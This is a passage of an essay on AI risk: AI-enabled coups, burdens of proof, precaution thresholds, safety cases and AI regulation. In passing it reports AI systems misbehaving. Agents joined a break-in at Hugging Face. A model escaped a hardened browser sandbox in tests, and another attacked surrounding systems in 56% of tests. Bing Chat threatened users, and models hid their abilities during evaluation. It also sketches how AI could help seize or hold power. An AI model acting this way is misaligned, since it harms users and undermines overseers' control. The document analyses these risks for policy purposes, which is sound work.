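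Pinker also objects that freedom of thought depends almost entirely on norms and institutions, and hardly at all on technology. Governments that relied on quills and inkwells burned heretics, and Britain jailed Bertrand Russell for pacifism when the most advanced technology was the wireless. Today the most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest. Democracies could have put a camera in every bar and bedroom, but they lack the will and the means to impose this on people who are used to speaking freely.

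This is reasonable evidence that better technology doesn't automatically lead to tyranny. But norms have protected freedom partly because rulers needed the help of people who held those norms. A government that wanted to watch everyone had to pay people to do the watching, and some of them might object. Pinker's examples all come from a time when that was true, so they can't show what would happen if machines did the watching and the arresting. AI could also give governments the means that he says they lack.

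One might also object that coups have never needed many willing people. Most soldiers and officials wait to see who wins, so a plot needs only a small core of supporters and no effective resistance. If so, AI would matter less at the start of a coup than Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest. It could still matter a lot afterwards, when a new ruler needs people to go to work, collect taxes and put down strikes.

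The plotters would also need AI that controls weapons and runs much of the government. People would have to hand over that control beforehand, which would take time and give others a chance to object. They could insist, for instance, that no single person can command military AI, or that rival institutions use systems from different companies. These are good reasons to think such a coup is avoidable, but only if somebody takes the precautions.

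AI systems might refuse to help with a coup. If developers trained them to reject orders to overthrow a government, they could be a better check than human soldiers, who can be bribed or frightened. But the people best placed to attempt a coup may be those who control the training. Wang and colleagues describe a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI uses for internal evaluations and never trained to refuse harmful requests. There are legitimate reasons to have such a model, and it was nowhere near capable of a coup. But it shows that a company can have a version of its AI that doesn't refuse harmful requests, even if the version its customers use does.

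Copies of one model are also likely to make the same choice, so a thousand copies may not be a much better check than one. In the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, some agents refused to take part, but most joined in.

A leader who relied on AI to seize power would have to trust it to hand that power over. If the AI stopped obeying, a leader who had dismissed the human soldiers and officials would have few people left to help. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it shouldn't reassure the rest of us much, because if such a coup failed, AI could be left in charge.

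### What about human restraint?

People who argue from human wrongdoing often leave out how peaceful and cooperative humans usually are. Most people never kill anyone, and most countries are at peace with their neighbours most of the time. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. History books give wars a lot of space because wars change things and people remember them, so anyone who learned about people only from history books would overestimate how violent we are.

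Humans' record of both decency and wrongdoing counts against the idea that intelligence inevitably leads to domination. It also gives language models many examples of good behaviour to learn from. But it is less reassuring about the misuse of AI. Ordinary people can prevent a crime that needs a thousand helpers by refusing to take part, but if the crime needs only one person, the risk depends on the least decent person with access. If 20 people could each use AI to seize power and each independently had a 99% chance of resisting the temptation, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one of them gave in.

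Much past restraint also came from fear of the consequences. Countries with nuclear weapons have avoided using them partly because others could retaliate. An AI system, or a person with exclusive control of one, might not face an opponent able to retaliate.

### Would AI be a better ruler?

Human misconduct alone supports neither the view that we would be better off with AI in charge nor the view that a machine made by creatures like us would be even worse. People have drawn both conclusions from human history, but that history shows only how badly people have governed. A comparison also needs evidence about how AI would govern.

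The four conclusions also limit what someone can consistently say about replacing human rulers with AI. If AI copies the worst of human behaviour, the change would not get rid of the rulers' faults. If Pinker is right that cruelty and ambition come from evolution, an AI ruler might lack them, which is a point in its favour. But sympathy and a sense of fairness probably come from evolution too, so an AI ruler might also lack those. Anyone who expects it to have the virtues without the vices is relying on its training, and Dubiński and colleagues have shown that a model can pass the usual tests and still behave badly in other situations.

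Bad human rulers grow old and die, and they need people to carry out their orders. These weaknesses have often helped their subjects. An AI ruler might have neither, so a mistake in choosing one could be much harder to correct. That matters even if AI would probably govern better than we do. A person who ruled through obedient AI would still die eventually, but might not need other people to carry out orders, so that mistake could also be much harder to correct.

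## How much proof is needed when the harm could be catastrophic?

You can sensibly act on a claim you don't believe. Someone who thinks a gun is probably unloaded still has good reason not to point it at anyone. Actions should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong, as well as on the evidence that should determine our beliefs. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% believes it won't happen, but can still support precautions against it.

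Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, call a burden of proof prudential when one kind of mistake would be much worse than the other, and evidential when only the plausibility of each side matters. Smoke alarms go off too easily because a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a missed fire can kill. Criminal courts require strong proof to convict because convicting an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one.

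The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that courts need burdens of proof because they have to make practical decisions. A court needs a level of belief at which it will act, and that level should depend on how bad each of the two possible errors would be. In many ordinary arguments, people only want to adjust how confident they are that something is true, and nothing special happens when their confidence passes 50% or 95%.

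The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the odds of guilt are better than 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in most civil cases.

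*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* argues, against Hahn and Oaksford, that a law-like burden can be used outside court. The two views are easy to reconcile when an argument is about what to do. Wigmore's investor has to hand over the money or keep it, and a government has to regulate AI developers or leave them alone. But people can stay undecided indefinitely about whether advanced AI is possible.

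### When a precaution is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a threshold for precautions. Suppose a loss of size L has probability p, and a precaution that costs C would remove a share e of that loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, you pay C and still face an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. The precaution is worth taking if

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

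If the precaution costs 1, the loss is 100 and the precaution removes half of it, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%.

| Chance of the loss | Expected loss without the precaution | Cost plus expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 3% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 |

A 2% threshold is far below any court's standard of proof, but people who want the precaution still need evidence that the chance of catastrophe is above 2% and that the precaution works. If the precaution removed only 5% of the loss, the threshold would rise to 20%. If it removed only 0.5%, it would not be worth taking even if the loss were certain. So someone who expects a catastrophe can still reasonably oppose a particular law.

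Pigliucci and Boudry also warn against considering only how bad a harm would be. Cancer is terrible, but people should ask how plausible it is that such weak radiation causes it before restricting mobile phones. If people ignore prior probabilities, Pigliucci and Boudry say, the precautionary approach can paralyse public policy.

The same forecast can justify one action and not another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will keep improving as fast as it has recently. That is probably too low to justify putting all their savings into AI companies, but high enough for a government to prepare for what such AI could do. The burden of proof seems to have shifted, although the forecast is the same.

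Some people reject the calculation because it needs a probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the risk from AGI because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). This is a fair complaint about precise figures. But a government that can't estimate the risk still has to choose, and if it turns down the precaution in the example, it is acting as though the chance were below 2%. It doesn't need an exact figure to ask whether that is reasonable.

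### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The threshold gets closer to zero as the possible loss grows, and this can lead to absurd results. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for £10 and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a thousand trillion people. You would pay £10 to save one life. By the formula, you should therefore pay him if there is even a one in a thousand trillion chance that he is telling the truth. If you say the chance is lower than that, he can threaten to kill more people.

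Philosophers have proposed several ways out:

- The probability should fall as the threat grows, because anyone can name a bigger number without having any more evidence for it.
- Opposite possibilities may cancel out. A different stranger might punish you for paying. Pigliucci and Boudry raise a similar doubt about Pascal's original wager, which assumes that God would punish unbelievers and not congratulate them on their critical thinking.
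- People could ignore probabilities below some cut-off, though a large risk can then disappear from view if someone divides it into enough small ones.
- There could be a limit to how bad a loss can count as being, but then past some point it wouldn't matter how many more people died.

None of these is fully satisfying, but the first is enough to dismiss the mugger, since he has offered no evidence at all.

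Critics sometimes say that fear of AI has the same form. Whether it does depends on the probability. Even at Dean Ball's figure of 0.01%, a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would mean 800,000 expected deaths. People already take precautions against risks this small. For example, the nuclear standard that Max Tegmark cites concerns a 0.01% chance per year of a meltdown, which would kill far fewer people.

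The comparison is more accurate when someone argues that the probability hardly matters because trillions of future people are at stake. If 10,000 trillion lives could be lost, a one in a billion chance of losing them amounts to ten million expected deaths, and evidence about AI is unlikely ever to bring the chance that low. Since almost no evidence would change the conclusion, the argument gives policymakers no reason to look at the evidence.

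### What a delay would cost

A precaution that slows AI also delays its benefits, and C should include that loss. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent some of those deaths, and a one-year delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The threshold is then the number of lives lost to the delay, divided by the product of eight billion and the share of the risk that the delay removes.

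| Deaths that AI would prevent each year | Threshold if the delay removes half the risk | Threshold if it removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 0.015% | 0.75% |
| 30 million | 0.75% | 37.5% |

Ball's 0.01% is just below the lowest of these thresholds. Tegmark's figure of over 90% is far above the highest, if losing control would be as bad as everyone dying. Most people's estimates are in between, and for them the answer depends on what AI would do for medicine and what developers would do with the extra year. The year might remove a large share of the risk if developers learned to control their systems, but it would remove hardly any if they only waited.

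The table leaves out future generations, and counting them would lower every threshold. Its thresholds also apply only if a delay wouldn't increase the risk. If careful developers stopped and reckless ones overtook them, the delay would increase the risk, and no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The precautionary principle, as Pigliucci and Boudry describe it, puts the burden of proof on people who say that a suspect action or policy is not harmful. In its strongest form, it forbids the action until they have proved it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this strong form forbids every course, including inaction, because every course carries risks. For example, a regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its safety is beyond doubt leaves patients untreated, and some of them may die, so the strong form would also forbid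 the delay until it was proved safe. Applied to AI, it would forbid both building it and delaying it.

One reply is to treat the status quo as the safe option, so that only new actions need proof. This stops the principle from contradicting itself, but the status quo may be dangerous too.

Another option is to reserve the precautionary principle for irreversible catastrophes. Sunstein supports a narrower principle of this kind. It favours caution about AI, because people can build a delayed technology later but can't undo an extinction. But delay could also cause irreversible losses, since patients might die whom AI would have saved, and AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Somebody therefore has to compare how likely the losses are on each side.

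The threshold directly compares the expected losses of the options. It can't rule out all of them, because at least one always has the lowest expected loss. But it still requires an argument about the numbers, which many people hoped the precautionary principle would make unnecessary.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the proposal that Ball and Tegmark debated, to ban superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The proposal places the burden of proof on people who want to build superintelligence. Scientific agreement is a demanding standard because it can come years after good evidence, as it did with the cause of stomach ulcers. Sunstein's objection has less force here than against a ban on all AI, because developers could still use less capable systems to look for new medicines. But anyone who thinks that only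 superintelligence could cure most diseases will count the lost cures as a harm of the ban.

### Danger shown, or danger not ruled out

A rule can require precautions only once somebody shows that a system is dangerous, or it can require them until somebody rules the danger out. These two rules lead to different decisions whenever the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests leave a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and one in ten models with that ability would cause the loss. Under the first rule, the developer can carry on because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, even though the 3% chance of the loss is enough to justify the precaution in the example above.

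Anthropic followed the second rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft of the model and against its use in making weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was capable enough to need them under its policy, but couldn't clearly rule this out. In the later trial, AI gave beginners no significant help in the laboratory, but that doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because Anthropic had to decide without those results.

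OpenAI did something similar in 2026 with its model Astra. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A High system could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying one. A Critical system could open new routes to severe harm, and also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model was Critical in cybersecurity. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the company had the right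 safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, it would have spent another 25 days developing a Critical model without all the safeguards that such a model requires. One case can't show how often this kind of caution is worthwhile. The caution also delayed parts of Astra's development, and OpenAI expects the new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including the defense of computer networks.

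The burden of proof also affects companies' incentives to look for danger. If a company faces restrictions only after someone shows that its AI is dangerous, it has a reason not to investigate. If the restrictions last until someone rules out danger, the company has a reason to run tests, although it may prefer tests that are unlikely to find anything. Someone outside the company therefore has to judge whether the tests were good enough.

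Nobody can rule a danger out completely, so the second rule also needs a number. OpenAI tested whether models given extremely hard hacking tasks would attack the systems around them instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on how many tests there were. A model that misbehaves on average once in 100 runs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving, and a 5% chance of getting through 300. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clean tests, and those tests have to resemble the situations the model will meet in use.

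OpenAI's framework also limits its main categories to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. This leaves out gradual harm of the kind that Kate Vredenburgh describes. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, and in 2025 it put systems that hide their abilities during tests in a separate research category, for risks that didn't yet meet the criteria. It makes sense for a company to start with the risks it can measure, but those it can't measure may be just as serious.

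### Safety cases

Developers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to argue that their systems are safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how this practice should apply to AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This puts the burden of proof on developers, but "safe enough" does not specify a standard of proof, so someone else must set it.

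Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases for AI, thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible. It says a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A regulator could then compare that limit with a threshold. For example, if a further precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 2%, and a sound safety case shows that the risk is below 1%, the developer can skip that precaution.

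The difficulty is that the safety case may be wrong. Suppose it puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the figure in the safety case. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance of a mistake. To lower it, the developer would do better to have outsiders check the argument than to bring its own estimate down to one in a billion.

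OpenAI's Astra model refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a test made up of attempts to trick it. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds other layers, such as software that looks for misuse and monitors that can stop the model. If three layers each failed one time in ten, independently of one another, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. But a trick that gets past the model might get past the monitors too, so a safety case also needs evidence that the layers don't fail together.

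In September 2026, OpenAI proposed practices for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the practices include tamper-proof records of what agents do and an alert system that can automatically pause a training run. The proposal didn't cover deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

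According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases, and a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to public release. OpenAI's own safety group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is a real burden of proof, and OpenAI says it has slowed releases. But OpenAI profits from releasing a model and also decides whether its own argument that the model is safe is good enough.

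### What developers have to show, and to whom

OpenAI says it will slow or stop any system if going ahead with it would be unacceptably risky and the company can't sufficiently safeguard it. Unlike a law, this is a promise that the company can withdraw.

The laws in force require less than the promise does. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the legal requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The California act requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. This is close to what lawyers call a burden of production, because developers have to provide information but don't have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. The EU's rules go further by requiring developers of the most capable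 models to assess and reduce the risks, but they don't require approval before release either.

OpenAI's proposals have differed in how much they would require developers to prove. In September 2026 it asked the United States to lead work on international safety standards. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* notes that these standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability.

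That is close to what Tegmark asked for, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that these scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. If nobody else can check a company's scores, the company could avoid the burden of proof by reporting that its model is still below the limit.

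| Rule | What developers have to show | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| California's act | Their safety approach and any serious incidents | Nobody has to approve a release |
| OpenAI's framework | That safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | The company |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Adequate safeguards at each capability limit | Not settled |
| October 2025 call | That superintelligence would be safe and controllable | Scientists, with the public's support |

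### Who produces the evidence?

All these rules need evidence, and AI companies have most of it. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, arguing that regulation has to rest on empirical evidence and science. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote that year that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that require a large commitment.

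Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that a high standard of proof can stop the evidence from ever appearing. They give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, and no rule required one. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A government that waits for evidence under these conditions depends on companies to volunteer evidence against themselves. OpenAI did let outsiders study the break-in at Hugging Face, but that was its own decision.

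A good record does not prove that a technology is safe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 9% chance that the next flight fails after nine straight successes, so the record was weak evidence of safety even without the engineers' warnings.

Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules limit how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce evidence. They list 15 such process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by independent outsiders,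 incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in early 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while the UK and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

The threshold explains why this can be sensible even when the risk seems too low to justify anything stronger. Take the earlier precaution, which costs 1 and halves a loss of 100. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a model is dangerous, in which case the loss has a 10% probability, and otherwise there is no risk. The overall probability is 1%, so the precaution isn't worth taking for every model. Now suppose a test can tell which models are dangerous:

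| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Always take the precaution | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Test, and take the precaution only if the model is dangerous | 0.1 × (1 + 5) = 0.6, plus the cost of the test |

The test is worth having if it costs less than 0.4, provided it is accurate and somebody acts on the result. So a sceptic who puts the risk below the threshold for restrictions could still support compulsory testing.

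Critics of process rules say that the paperwork burdens developers and leads to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that heavier rules would follow only if policymakers found the new information persuasive. The second answer is a little too optimistic, because officials can misread an alarming report. Still, it would be odd to ask for evidence-based policy and then oppose collecting evidence because it might change the policy.

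Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that it didn't disclose. This is a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. People have also demanded evidence for claims that turned out to be false.

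Bommasani and 19 co-authors returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and argued that policymakers shouldn't do nothing while they wait for evidence. They recommended monitoring harm after release, protecting independent researchers who test models in good faith, and requiring large AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices. Much of this matches the list from Casper and colleagues, and both groups now want governments to make companies reveal more.

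They still differ over testing before release. Bommasani and his co-authors want governments to encourage it, while Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require it and to insist on independent testers. Encouragement may be enough for companies that already want to test, but it is less likely to work on companies that expect bad results, whose results regulators most need to see.

Bommasani and his co-authors also suggest that governments decide in advance how they will respond to particular evidence, as they already do in disaster policy, for example. People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous could then agree on how to respond if a test produces a certain result. A sceptic who expects never to see that result gives up little by accepting such a rule, as long as somebody runs the test.
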